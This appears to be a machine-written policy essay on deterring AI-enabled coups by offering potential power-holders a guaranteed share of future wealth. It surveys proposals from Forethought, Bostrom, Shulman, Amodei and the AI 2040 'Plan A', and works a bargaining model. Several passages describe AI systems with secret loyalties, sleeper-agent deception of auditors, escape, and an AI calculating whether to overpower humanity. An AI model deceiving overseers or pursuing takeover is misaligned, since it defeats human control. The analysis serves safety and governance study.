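# Buying Off Selfish Power-Holders with Guaranteed Shares of Abundance

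## The bargain and the problem it is meant to solve

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could allow one person or a small group to take control of a state and never lose it. Most proposals to prevent this would make seizing power harder, through laws, audits and divided command over weapons. A few try to weaken the motive for seizing it. AI may also make the world enormously richer, so the rest of society could promise the people best placed to seize power a permanent and very generous share of the new wealth if they leave power divided. Someone who mainly wants comfort, safety and standing might then have little reason to try to take the rest.

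*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research group Forethought, describes a scenario where such an offer would fit. A company's AI systems take over all AI development, and progress accelerates. The company replaces all its employees, raises trillions of dollars, and builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive has his robots build an army of tiny drones, uses them against key military and government officials, and declares himself acting head of state.

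Suppose the government had offered him a deal earlier. He would give up sole command of the AI systems and the robots, let outsiders inspect both, and leave the courts, the legislature and the army alone. In return, he and his family would receive a fixed share of everything the economy produced from then on, which nobody could confiscate. He would be richer than any person in history. If he refused, he could still try to take everything, but he might die in the attempt.

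A *power-holder* is anyone in his position, meaning a person or small group able to seize or keep control of a state or of advanced AI. The fixed fraction he is offered is a *guaranteed share*. His *outside option* is what he can expect if he refuses the offer and tries to take everything. It equals the value of total control, reduced to account for the chance that he fails and what happens to him if he does. A man who would probably win has a good outside option and will demand a large share to give it up.

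### How a small group could seize a state

Coups have always needed accomplices, and even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse to cooperate. Forethought regards their reluctance as a crucial check on power that advanced AI could remove. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Leaders of undertakings that large have to persuade many people that the work is at least tolerable, but they would not have to persuade an AI workforce built to obey.

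The study, published in April 2025, concerns AI far more capable than the systems of that time. This AI outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers, and it can control robots that replace soldiers. Forethought thinks the people most likely to misuse it are the leaders of the foremost AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Their advantages differ. The head of an AI company decides how its engineers, and later its AI systems, build the next model. A head of state, as commander-in-chief, can demand obedience from military machines, while a senior officer may be one of the few people cleared to use the most dangerous hacking tools.

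One of the three risk factors Forethought names is singular loyalty, meaning AI systems that openly answer to a single leader. This can arise without anyone plotting it. In one example, a country threatened by a rival hurriedly buys AI-controlled robots and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. In some circumstances, the robots will then carry out an illegal order.

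Secret loyalty is harder to catch. The systems appear to serve the army or the public but work for someone else, most likely an executive at the company that built them. If AI has already replaced the company's researchers, he can tell it to make the next generation loyal to him. That generation passes the loyalty on to its successor, and eventually the army buys a system loyal to him without his having to tamper with it. Researchers have already trained AI "sleeper agents" that hide their aims. Forethought concedes that such deception is currently basic and easy to discover, but the worry is that better systems could hide their loyalty from auditors whose own AI is weaker.

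The remaining factor is exclusive access to the most capable systems. Rising costs, faster progress at the frontier and government centralisation could all reduce the number of leading projects, and secrecy and automation could reduce the number of people with full access within each project. Someone with that access could design and build his own force, as the chief executive with the drones does, so he might not need the army to have adopted AI. His force would not have to match the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other units from intervening.

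These factors reinforce one another. In another of the study's scenarios, Dr. Nathan Reeves, head of a centralised American project, uses openly obedient AI researchers to plant secret loyalties in military systems, and later has combat robots surround the White House. The resulting regime could also last far longer than one installed by an ordinary coup. A ruler with an AI army and an AI workforce can dismiss even his allies. Strikes lose their force once nobody needs the strikers' labour, and, as 80,000 Hours points out, AI systems might preserve a dictator's values after his death.

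This argument rests on reasoning about how AI could enable a coup, and there is no AI-enabled coup on record to test it against. 80,000 Hours also gives reasons why power might stay spread out. AI capabilities may level off, or the feedback from AI improving AI may turn out weak. People who hold power now will defend it, and a plotter who doubts that his own AI will obey him has reason to hesitate. These are good reasons to doubt any particular scenario, but weaker reasons to do nothing, because the outcome would be so hard to undo.

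The remedies that Forethought recommends mostly reduce the opportunity for a coup: rules that forbid AI systems to assist one, audits for hidden loyalties, several independent suppliers of military AI, and wider access to powerful systems. But the study also supports the case for a bargain by observing that many people might never plan a coup and would act only if they had an easy chance. Such a person is not set on ruling, so a good alternative could plausibly dissuade him. Safeguards and guaranteed shares also support each other, because the less likely a coup is to succeed, the smaller the share needed to make it unattractive.

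Timing probably matters for the same reason. Before anyone knows who will be able to seize power, even the most powerful people have an interest in stopping whoever it turns out to be. Contenders who still fear one another should accept a smaller guaranteed share than someone who is already sure of winning.

### Who holds such positions in late 2026

Several of these people met President Donald Trump at the White House on 29 September 2026. *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (TechSpot, 2026) lists Elon Musk of SpaceX, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia among the executives there. Sam Altman, who leads OpenAI, was giving a keynote at the company's own event. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic,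 Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page safety accord that day. The accord appears to be wholly voluntary, with no stated penalty for breaking it. The fortunes at stake are already large. Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

The obvious military figures are Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Caine now tells American forces to assume that autonomous systems will hunt them (Harper, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*, 2026). Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to advance robotic forces across the services. It is due to start work in late 2027 (Trevithick, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*, 2026). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term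 deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the hurry to get it ready.

None of this is evidence that any of these people wants to seize power. They matter because of the posts they hold, and their successors will matter just as much.

### Why abundance changes the sums

Paying off a would-be ruler is difficult because a country is worth more to him than anything its treasury can offer. Very large growth could change this by making even a tiny share of total wealth larger than any fortune in history. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) suggests that after AI automates the economy, the people who decide how society goes could be millions or even billions of times richer than people are today. It puts the current wealth of all the world's billionaires at around $16 trillion. If that wealth grew a millionfold, one ten-millionth of it would be $1.6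 trillion. By 80,000 Hours' figure, the three richest men alive are worth around $1 trillion combined.

The multiplication is only an illustration. Nobody knows how large the growth will be, which is one reason to promise a share instead of a fixed sum. The bargain applies this kind of arithmetic to the powerful, but people more often apply it to the poor. For example, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about wealth after an AI boom, raises the possibility that even a tiny amount of redistribution would let the poor live like kings.

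Abundance also enlarges the prize for seizing power. Whether it makes a deal easier depends on how much the power-holder values what he could gain beyond his guaranteed share. His preferences are *satiable* if a small part of the available resources almost fully satisfies them. Good houses, the best doctors, a long life and security for his children are expensive today, but they would take only a tiny fraction of an economy a million times larger. Once he has them, the rest of the world's wealth adds little, and risking his life for it looks foolish.

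To someone with *linear* preferences, twice the resources are always twice as good. A ten-millionth share is only a ten-millionth as good to them as the whole, however rich it makes them. Growth doesn't help, because the share and the whole grow at the same rate.

Selfish wants usually run into rapidly diminishing returns, according to Forethought, but nothing guarantees that they can be satisfied. Somebody might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want ever more copies of himself or shrines to his own image. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* describes a person "collecting galaxies like stamps". The desire to outrank others poses a different problem, because two rivals cannot both have the larger monument, however abundant resources are.

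Billionaires donate about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return. Forethought takes this as weak evidence that greater wealth will not by itself make people spend a larger fraction on others. It may also be weak evidence that people do not quickly satisfy their own wants, because those who had run out of personal uses for money ought to find it easier to give away.

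*The value of moral diversity*, also by Forethought, is more hopeful. In its toy model, most power-holders are "easygoers", and only a few have goals that can absorb vast resources. When the resources of space are auctioned, the easygoers bid up the price of the Milky Way and nearby galaxies, while everything further out stays cheap. The author finds it somewhat plausible that most people today resemble the easygoers, but says this could change if people reflect on what they want, if their ordinary wants are satisfied, or if technology lets them benefit personally from consuming on a huge scale. The last possibility is a problem for the bargain, because the technology that makes the guaranteed share possible might also create new things to want.

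### Selfish rulers and ideologues

A *selfish ruler* mainly wants safety, comfort, wealth and status for himself and those close to him, while an *ideologue* mainly wants the world to conform to a doctrine and will sacrifice personal comfort for it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on history's most destructive movements, describes the most extreme ideologues as having three traits: absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a readiness to use any means. Such a person may see compromise as betrayal, in which case offering a larger payment would achieve nothing.

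But an ideologue need not be a fanatic. Dr. Reeves at first fears that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into a weapon, and he eventually promises the country "a more rational governance structure". Offering him a fortune probably would not have stopped him.

The essay on fanaticism counts ideology as a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. One of the two exceptions is King Leopold II's Congo, where greed was the main motive, though colonial racism also played a part. If future power-holders resembled the perpetrators on that list, an offer that works only on the greedy would fail to prevent most of the harm. But a list of the worst atrocities is a poor sample of the people who might one day control advanced AI, and Leopold's case shows that greed can also kill on an enormous scale.

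Real people mix selfish motives with conviction. The essay treats fanaticism as a matter of degree, and finds true believers, cynical opportunists and conformists inside the same movements. The same chief executive may want to live for centuries in luxury and believe that nobody else can be trusted with the technology, and money can satisfy only the first motive.

### What the bargain needs

The offer to the chief executive can work only if the share can satisfy him. For that, he must want things mostly for himself, those wants must be mostly satiable, and his outside option must not be so good that he prefers the gamble.

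He must also believe the promise. After he hands over the robots, he cannot punish a government that changes its mind, and payments meant to run for centuries will outlast every official who agreed to them. He needs a *credible guarantee*, a promise he has good reason to think others will keep after he has given up his power. The bargain would leave him dependent on the government, much as the public would be dependent on him if he won. 80,000 Hours notes that people under an all-powerful ruler might still live in great material comfort, but only if the ruler chose to allow it.

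Finally, everyone else has to be able to accept the price, since they are the ones paying it. A ten-millionth of future wealth may be a small sum to them, but it still rewards the recipient for being dangerous. Other people may notice that being dangerous is profitable, and the recipient may use his fortune to buy back the influence he sold.

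## Who has proposed sharing future wealth to prevent a seizure of power

Several writers have proposed using future wealth to make a struggle for power less attractive. Most of their proposals are offers to AI systems, rival governments or everyone alive, so the reader has to work out what a company head or a general would get. None is quite the contract that the government might have offered the chief executive with the drones.

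### An offer to machines

An early version of the idea comes from a debate about AI systems that might turn on their makers. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any sufficiently capable AI would try to protect itself and acquire resources, since both help with nearly any goal. If so, an AI that could overpower humanity would have a reason to do it. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considered an AI that might win such a fight but could also lose it. This AI is less dangerous partly because it might fail, and partly because the risk of losing makes cooperation more attractive and so gives it less motive to fight.

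Suppose the AI values victory at 100 and defeat at 0. If cooperating with people is worth only 10 to it, fighting is the better choice whenever its chance of victory exceeds 10%. If cooperation is worth 95, it needs a better than 95% chance. In general, fighting pays only when

p > (C − D) / (V − D)

where p is the probability of victory, and V, D and C are the values the AI places on victory, defeat and cooperation.

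Shulman draws two pieces of advice from this comparison, in case nobody manages to build AI that is reliably safe. Developers could build systems whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy, so that cooperation gives them nearly everything victory would. People could also credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what a threatening system would get by cooperating and by winning. Humanity would give the AI enough to keep it peaceful. Shulman sets no figure or date, and the advice relies on the AI believing the commitment.

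Applying this to human rulers is an inference, and only part of it carries over. A developer has some influence over what an AI wants, but a company board or an electorate can at best favor candidates whose ambitions are already modest. The commitment to reward cooperation carries over much better, because humans and AIs face the same comparison between a sure gain and a gamble.

### When the winner pays everyone else

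Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, ask how the world should divide its wealth after superintelligence arrives, that is, AI that greatly outperforms people in every area. They look for policies that people of almost any political persuasion should favour more strongly once such AI is on the way, rather than defending a theory of justice.

A guaranteed minimum for everyone is one of these policies, because growth could make it very cheap. They imagine an economy so large that 5% of its output would pay every person on Earth $40,000 a year. World output would have to reach about $6 quadrillion, 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, depending on how one compares prices between countries. Output per person has doubled about every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace the roughly six doublings needed would take more than two hundred years. The economist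 Robin Hanson, whom they cite, has argued that doublings could come every year or even every month after human-level machine intelligence arrives.

In such an economy, an extremely rich state could give the whole world an excellent quality of life with 0.1% of its output. A poor state that spends the same fraction on foreign aid hardly helps anybody. Whether the rich state gave 0.1% or 10% would matter much less than whether it gave anything. Bostrom and colleagues call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity.

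The arithmetic is the same as for the guaranteed share, but the money flows in the opposite direction. Whoever ends up with the wealth pays people who never had any power. Bostrom and colleagues see two ways to secure this. Many actors with different values could each keep some influence over the future, or, if one actor becomes extremely powerful, that actor could turn out to be slightly generous. Relying on the winner's generosity means letting someone win with no guarantee that they will share. A selfish ruler could make the rest of humanity comfortable for a fraction of a percent of his income and still choose not to.

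Their argument about fairness fits the chief executive even less well. Everyone alive bears some of the risk from superintelligence, including a little girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of it, so she should share in the gains if things go well. A buy-out is closer to the reverse, since it pays the man who creates the risk.

They also limit the principle to wants that nobody directly opposes and that compete with other people's wants only for resources. A large house for the chief executive's children might qualify. But people would surely oppose rewarding someone for having been in a position to stage a coup, even if the reward took only a small part of the economy.

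Other parts of the paper support a bargain. Nobody is sure who will build advanced AI, and most people gain less from each additional dollar, so nearly everyone would benefit from a kind of insurance in which the winners share with the losers. Bostrom and colleagues think something similar holds for power, because most people would rather be certain of running their own lives than take a 10% chance of running ten people's lives and a 90% chance of having no power. But someone who has fought his way to the top of a state or an AI company may well be an exception.

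They also want continuity, so that wealth and influence neither become concentrated in a few hands nor suddenly change owners. This ought to appeal to people who already have a great deal, because an incumbent who expects to keep his place has less reason to seize everything before somebody else does. But the paper sets out aims and leaves concrete policies to later work, so it names no institution that would make or protect the payments.

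*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes something much closer to a contract. An AI company promises in advance to give humanity at large a significant part of any profits so large that only an economically transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. One example is annual profits above 1% of world output, or about $800 billion on the 2017 figures that Bostrom and colleagues use. The promise costs a company little when it signs, because it will probably never get that rich, and a court could later enforce it like any other contract.

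Under the clause, the potential power-holder pays, but the owners keep the remainder, with a clear legal title and perhaps some public goodwill. For a selfish founder, that remainder could act as a guaranteed share. However, O'Keefe and colleagues meant the clause to spread the benefits of AI, and stopping coups is at most a side effect. It works only while courts can make the company pay, and a chief executive who declared himself head of state would have little reason to worry about a breach of contract.

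### Giving everyone a stake

Bostrom proposed a different arrangement in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can. One or more companies would develop it within a government framework, and investors worldwide could buy shares in those companies. Stronger corporate governance and protection against confiscation would make the shares worth holding. A foreign government or pension fund that owned part of the leading project would gain from its success, and so would have less reason to race against it or sabotage it.

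Under this model, investors buy shares at the market price before the great wealth arrives, so what they get later depends on how much they could afford to invest. Founders of AI companies would do very well, since they already own large stakes. But a founder would own his stake whether or not he gave up sole command of the AI systems, so he could hold his shares while plotting to seize power, which the chief executive's contract forbids.

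In 2018, the philosopher William MacAskill, now at Forethought, used a simpler division as an illustration, giving every living person an equal part of the universe. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that humanity could eventually reach between 10^18 and 10^20 stars. Shared among the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, that comes to about 130 million to 13 billion stars each.

A general and his cook would receive the same amount, which has the advantage of not rewarding anyone for being dangerous. If 130 million stars are enough for a selfish general, he needs no special deal, only confidence that he will get them. But an equal share is no use to him if he mainly wants to have more than his cook.

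Equal shares also give people a reason to multiply themselves. Bostrom and colleagues worry that digital minds with voting rights could copy themselves to win elections, and the same method would work for claiming stars. They discuss a rule that anyone who creates a new voter must split their own vote with it. Shares in the universe could follow the same rule, or go only to people alive on a particular day.

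### Offers to rival governments

Of these proposals, the most open bargain with rulers comes from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who might one day be offered such a bargain himself. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) suggests that a coalition of democracies should get ahead in AI by scaling up quickly, securing its supply chain and keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority, and would offer the benefits of AI to a widening circle of countries that supported its strategy. Eventually, even its worst adversaries would be better off giving up competition with the democracies so that they could receive the same benefits and avoid fighting a stronger opponent.

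In terms of Shulman's comparison, Amodei's proposal both raises the value of cooperating and lowers a rival's chance of victory. But it offers countries "the benefits of AI" rather than a fixed share, and it offers their leaders nothing personally. A dictator who expects to lose office if he stops competing gains little from the medicines his people receive. The offer is also most persuasive once the coalition is far ahead, so a rival who sees that moment coming while his supply of chips shrinks might prefer to act early.

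Plan A instead offers China, the main rival of the United States, a tie in the AI race. The plan appears in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), a scenario by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues, which they present as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the two countries agree to slow down, and nobody builds superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that China accepts partly because it shares American fears about AI and partly because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie improves its position.

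Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. Each sends inspectors to the other's data centres, and together they control the supply of new chips. The planners estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. Each side could also destroy the other's data centres. Both governments would therefore do poorly outside the agreement, which probably does more to hold it together than the prospect of riches.

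Plan A's reasoning is much stronger for China than for America. It tries to show foreign governments behaving as they really would, but it stipulates that American leaders make wise choices. America is ahead and gives up the most by accepting a tie. Plan A therefore shows how a deal might attract a contender who expects to lose, but it assumes that the one who expects to win will agree, and that is who a guaranteed share has to persuade.

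Plan A gives other countries data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of future income from AI in return for following the rules. Astral Codex Ten calls this a nice gesture that is not strictly necessary, because no other country could do much with AI anyway. Citizens receive an annual dividend tied to the production of computing power. It starts at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. This 64-fold rise in two years is about as much growth as Bostrom and colleagues needed for their basic income.

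Even this does not end the rivalry. If the American and Chinese economies started at the same size, and the American one grew by 150% a year while the Chinese one grew by 100%, the American economy would be nine times as large after a decade, and America could easily crush China. Plan A therefore confines AI-driven growth to special zones that all the parties monitor. Similarly, a ruler with a guaranteed share can become extremely rich and still be in danger if somebody else grows faster.

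Plan A may benefit China's leader most by letting him keep his job. Around 2040, the governments hand control of weapons to AI systems they have tested for years. The American president and China's leader still make day-to-day decisions, but the AI in charge of the missiles refuses to help anyone who attempts a coup. China's leader gives up any chance of ruling the world, but he keeps control of China and no longer has to fear an American attack. This resembles the offer to the chief executive, except that China's leader gets continued power over other people, possibly for a very long time.

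Plan A offers the heads of AI companies no comparable deal. It makes AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, which weakens the company heads' alternatives to cooperating but doesn't buy them off. The plan does include Shulman's idea. If AI systems escape or come close to escaping, people prepare to trade with them before treating them as outright enemies.

### Who gets the galaxies

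Plan A's largest shares lie in space. Its authors put the details in an epilogue and a supplement because they feared that Washington policymakers would balk at reading about auctions of galaxies. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, describes the scheme as giving people claims on space resources that they may trade for property on Earth. Plan A's authors also float releasing resources slowly, with 10% now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium, and setting aside 10% for people who behaved altruistically. The supplement suggests that every probe sent to another star system carry a superintelligent guard to protect the claims. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops this suggestion and adds that people in distant star systems could ask the guards to enforce contracts between them.

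Trading could deliver a vast share to today's power-holders without any special bargain, because someone who controls a leading AI company would start with far more money than most sellers. The critic compares the scheme to Russia after communism, where citizens received vouchers for state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and control passed to a few people within a decade. A commenter on the announcement of *AI 2040* instead expects most people to keep their shares. If everyone receives roughly a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, there may not be enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority to sell.

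The Russian comparison is based on real events, but many of those sellers needed cash. People with a dividend of $1.6 million a year would not, and they might keep their galaxies out of curiosity alone. Nobody has ever sold a galaxy, so it is hard to say more about the price.

The critic would rather ban all sales of the claims, loans against them, and thousand-year leases. American law already prevents people from signing away their Social Security benefits and most pension rights. A similar ban could be useful in a deal with a power-holder, because it would prevent him from buying up everyone else's claims and prevent others from pressuring him into giving up his own.

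Plan A warns that if people expect space to be divided by bargaining power, they will spend the crucial years competing for power instead of cooperating to reduce risk. An offer to the chief executive has the same weakness if its size depends on how much damage he could do.

### Paying people who are easy to satisfy

Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill come closer to the principle behind the guaranteed share in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay about whether moral agreement, or trade and compromise, will lead humanity to a nearly ideal future. They advise giving a small fraction of resources to people whose views are easy to satisfy. People who want ordinary comforts then get almost everything they care about, and nearly all the resources remain for those with larger ambitions.

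Moorhouse and MacAskill's advice follows from their doubt that people will ever agree on what a good future looks like. A surprising number of readers of earlier drafts thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of producing a nearly ideal world, because with superintelligent advisers he would work out what is truly valuable and come to want it. If they were right, there would be much less reason to pay anyone to leave power divided. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this view is too optimistic. People who start with different values and reflect in different ways may end up further apart, even if none of them makes a factual mistake, and a dictator may have no interest in where his reflections lead. Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in partial agreement combined with trade, though only under the right conditions.

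Moorhouse and MacAskill choose recipients for this kind of trade by what those people value, whether or not they are dangerous. A selfish ruler with modest wants would suit such a trade, but making him an offer is again an inference from their proposal. The trade also reverses the usual logic of buying people off, because the person who asks for least is the easiest to include and a threat adds nothing to his claim.

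In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, David Althaus and his co-authors remark that malevolent but self-centred people are probably easier to buy out than fanatics. They mention this only in passing and don't say who would pay, how much, or how the deal would be guaranteed. But they state the bargain's central assumption more directly than the longer proposals do.

The same essay attributes 16% of deaths from mass violence since 1800, or about 40 million, to actors without fanatical motives, which gives some idea of how much such buy-outs could prevent. The share that bribes could have prevented may be larger, because the essay also notes that the leaders of fanatical movements were often malignant narcissists, and some of them might have accepted money. But they might instead have wanted adoration, which is harder to guarantee by contract than wealth.

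### The proposals side by side

Amodei and Plan A directly propose offers to the leaders of rival states, and Althaus and his co-authors directly discuss selfish individuals. The other proposals only imply an offer to a human power-holder.

| Proposal | Who pays whom | How much and when | Enforcement | Offer to human power-holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman, 2010 | Humanity pays AI systems | Enough to make cooperation nearly as good as victory; no date | A credible commitment | Implied |
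| Bostrom and colleagues, 2020 | The newly rich pay everyone | A minute fraction of resources, such as 5% of output for a basic income; after superintelligence | Left to later work | Implied |
| Windfall Clause, 2020 | AI companies pay humanity | A significant part of extreme profits; when profits pass a threshold | Contract law | Implied: owners keep the rest |
| Open global investment, 2025 | Investors buy shares in AI companies | Whatever they can afford; before the wealth arrives | Company law and protection against confiscation | Implied |
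| Amodei, 2024 | Democracies pay cooperating states | The benefits of AI, with no fixed share; as the coalition grows | Military superiority | Direct, to rival states |
| MacAskill, 2018 | Nobody pays; living people divide the universe | Equal parts; no date | None specified | Implied: the same share as everyone else |
| Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025 (Forethought) | People with larger ambitions leave resources to the easily satisfied | A small fraction; no date | Trade under the right conditions | Implied |
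| Althaus and co-authors, 2026 (*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*) | No payer named; selfish, malevolent people receive | No figure or date | None specified | Direct, but only a remark |
| Plan A, 2026 (AI Futures Project) | Participating states share AI wealth with one another and with citizens | A dividend of $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035; claims on space later | Inspections, the threat to destroy computing centres, and later AI guards | Direct, to states; nothing comparable for company heads |

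## How large a share a selfish ruler would accept

None of these proposals calculates the smallest share a human power-holder would accept. Shulman's comparison between fighting and cooperating can be used to calculate it, once the comparison includes the chance that people break their promise. Depending on what he wants, that share could be about a billionth of everything or more than half of it.

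### The acceptance condition

Suppose the chief executive with the robots believes that he would succeed in seizing power with probability p, and that the government would keep its promise with probability q. Having everything is worth 1 to him, and a failed seizure or a broken promise is worth 0. A guaranteed share s is worth u(s), which is between 0 and 1.

A seizure gives him a chance p of getting 1 and otherwise nothing, so on average it is worth p. The offer gives him a chance q of getting u(s), so it is worth q times u(s). He accepts if

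q · u(s) ≥ p

The answer now depends on how quickly u(s) grows with s. For someone with satiable preferences, a simple choice is

u(s) = s / (s + k)

where k is a very small fraction of all resources. A share of exactly k is worth one half, which means he would as soon have it for certain as toss a coin for everything. Nine times k is worth 90% of everything to him, and 99 times k is worth 99%. Putting this into the condition gives q · s ≥ p · (s + k). Collecting the terms in s gives, to a very close approximation,

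s ≥ kp / (q − p)

as long as q is greater than p.

If k is one billionth, p is 50% and q is 90%, the smallest share he accepts is 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25 billionths of everything. In the $6 quadrillion economy that Bostrom and colleagues imagine, that comes to $7.5 million a year. Nobody knows the right value of k, and the price rises in proportion to it. If k were one millionth, he would want $7.5 billion a year, which such an economy could still easily afford.

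With linear preferences, u(s) is simply s, and the condition becomes s ≥ p/q. With the same probabilities, the minimum share is 0.5 / 0.9, or about 56% of everything. Giving him that much would defeat the purpose, because power would hardly be divided if one man owned most of the economy.

| Chance that a seizure succeeds (p) | Chance that the promise holds (q) | Smallest share, satiable preferences (k = one billionth) | Smallest share, linear preferences |
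|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.125 billionths | 11% |
| 50% | 90% | 1.25 billionths | 56% |
| 80% | 90% | 8 billionths | 89% |
| 50% | 60% | 5 billionths | 83% |
| 50% | 51% | 50 billionths | 98% |
| 90% | 80% | No share is enough | No share is enough |

If his wants are satiable, there is little reason to bargain over the size of his share. A millionth of everything would be worth 99.9% as much to him as total control, and with q at 90% he would accept it whenever his chance of success was below 89.9%. Offering a thousandth instead would give him a thousand times as much but raise that limit only to just under 90%.

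These numbers are illustrations of how the bargain works, not predictions. In a footnote to their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill say they think most people today probably do not rank outcomes precisely enough to express the ranking in numbers. The same is probably true of most chief executives. Still, anyone choosing between a safe fortune and a coup has to weigh the same things, however roughly.

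### When no share is enough

Nothing is worth more to the power-holder than having everything, so u(s) cannot exceed 1 and the offer cannot be worth more than q. If he thinks his coup has a 90% chance of succeeding and the government has an 80% chance of keeping its word, he will turn down even a promise of the entire economy.

It may seem wrong to count a failed coup as zero, when the plotter could end up in prison or dead. But a government that breaks its promise could put him in the same prison. Suppose either outcome costs him d, so that it is worth −d instead of 0. He then accepts if

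q · u(s) − (1 − q) · d ≥ p − (1 − p) · d

which rearranges to

q · (u(s) + d) ≥ p · (1 + d)

The left side can't exceed q · (1 + d), so q must still be at least as large as p. If he trusts the offer too little to meet that condition, making both outcomes more painful won't lead him to accept it.

A ruler who fears prison will accept a smaller share if the offer is believable. Suppose prison is as bad as total control is good, so d is 1. With p at 50% and q at 90%, the smallest share the satiable ruler would accept falls from 1.25 billionths to 0.125 billionths, and the linear ruler's falls from 56% to 11%.

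An offer can work with q below p if a failed coup would leave him worse off than a broken promise. Suppose a failed coup would cost him his life, which he counts as −1, while a government that broke its word would stop the payments and leave him at 0. Suppose also that p, the chance that the coup succeeds, is 90%, and q, the chance that the government keeps its word, is 85%. The coup is then worth 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8, and the offer is worth 0.85 times u(s). He accepts a share of 16 billionths, even though he trusts his robots more than he trusts the government. Limiting what he would lose if the deal collapsed could therefore achieve more than raising the payment. Making him believe the promise is a separate and harder problem.

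Both probabilities are his own estimates, and the government cannot see them. Assadi explains in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that two rational parties can miss a mutually beneficial deal because they have different information about their relative strength. The chief executive knows more than the government about how reliably his AI systems obey him, and he has a reason to exaggerate. If his wants are satiable, the government loses little by believing him, because the share he demands only rises from 1.25 to 8 billionths when he claims an 80% chance instead of 50%. If his wants are linear, the same exaggeration raises his demand by a third of the economy.

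### Why diminishing returns are not enough

People between these two extremes value each additional dollar less than the last but always want more. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* considers several such preferences while asking who would pay for things that many people value for moral reasons, such as ending poverty. In the acceptance condition, these preferences lead to very different minimum shares. The examples below keep p at 50% and q at 90%.

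Suppose the value a ruler places on a share s of the world's resources grows with the square root of s, so that he needs four times the resources to be twice as satisfied. He accepts if the square root of s is at least 0.56, so even with these strongly diminishing returns he wants a share of at least 31%.

A ruler with logarithmic preferences would accept a much smaller share. Each tenfold increase in wealth is worth roughly the same to him, so going from a million dollars to ten million is about as good as going from ten million to a hundred million. If the whole economy is a billion times as large as one comfortable income, he accepts about one ten-thousandth of it. That is 80,000 times what the satiable ruler wanted, but probably affordable. A ruler whose satisfaction rises steadily up to a fixed amount of wealth and then stops would accept the smallest share of all. If a billionth of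 the economy fully satisfies him, he accepts 0.56 billionths.

If the economy grows another thousandfold, the smallest share the logarithmic ruler would accept falls from a ten-thousandth to about five millionths. The satiable ruler's share falls a thousandfold, provided that his wants stay the same size. The square-root ruler still demands 31%. Abundance reduces the share needed only if the power-holder's satisfaction levels off fast enough, and diminishing returns alone don't guarantee that it does.

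Assadi states a similar condition for bargains in general. Greater wealth makes more deals acceptable if people's satisfaction grows logarithmically with wealth, or more slowly, and if refusing to bargain carries a substantial risk. Researchers generally think that satisfaction does grow this slowly. Assadi quotes Ben Garfinkel, who grants that prosperity also increases what the winner of a conflict gains, but concludes from empirical evidence that people become satisfied quickly enough for conflict to lose its appeal. Assadi warns that this is a fact about modern psychology and could change.

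### Whether selfish wants level off

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al.) presumes, without a survey to support it, that most people would be selfishly content with "a galaxy or two", and that the more frugal might be content with one solar system. A galaxy like the Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, which is between a ten-millionth and a billionth of all the stars that Bostrom and colleagues think humanity could reach. A k of one billionth is therefore a reasonable guess if the presumption is right.

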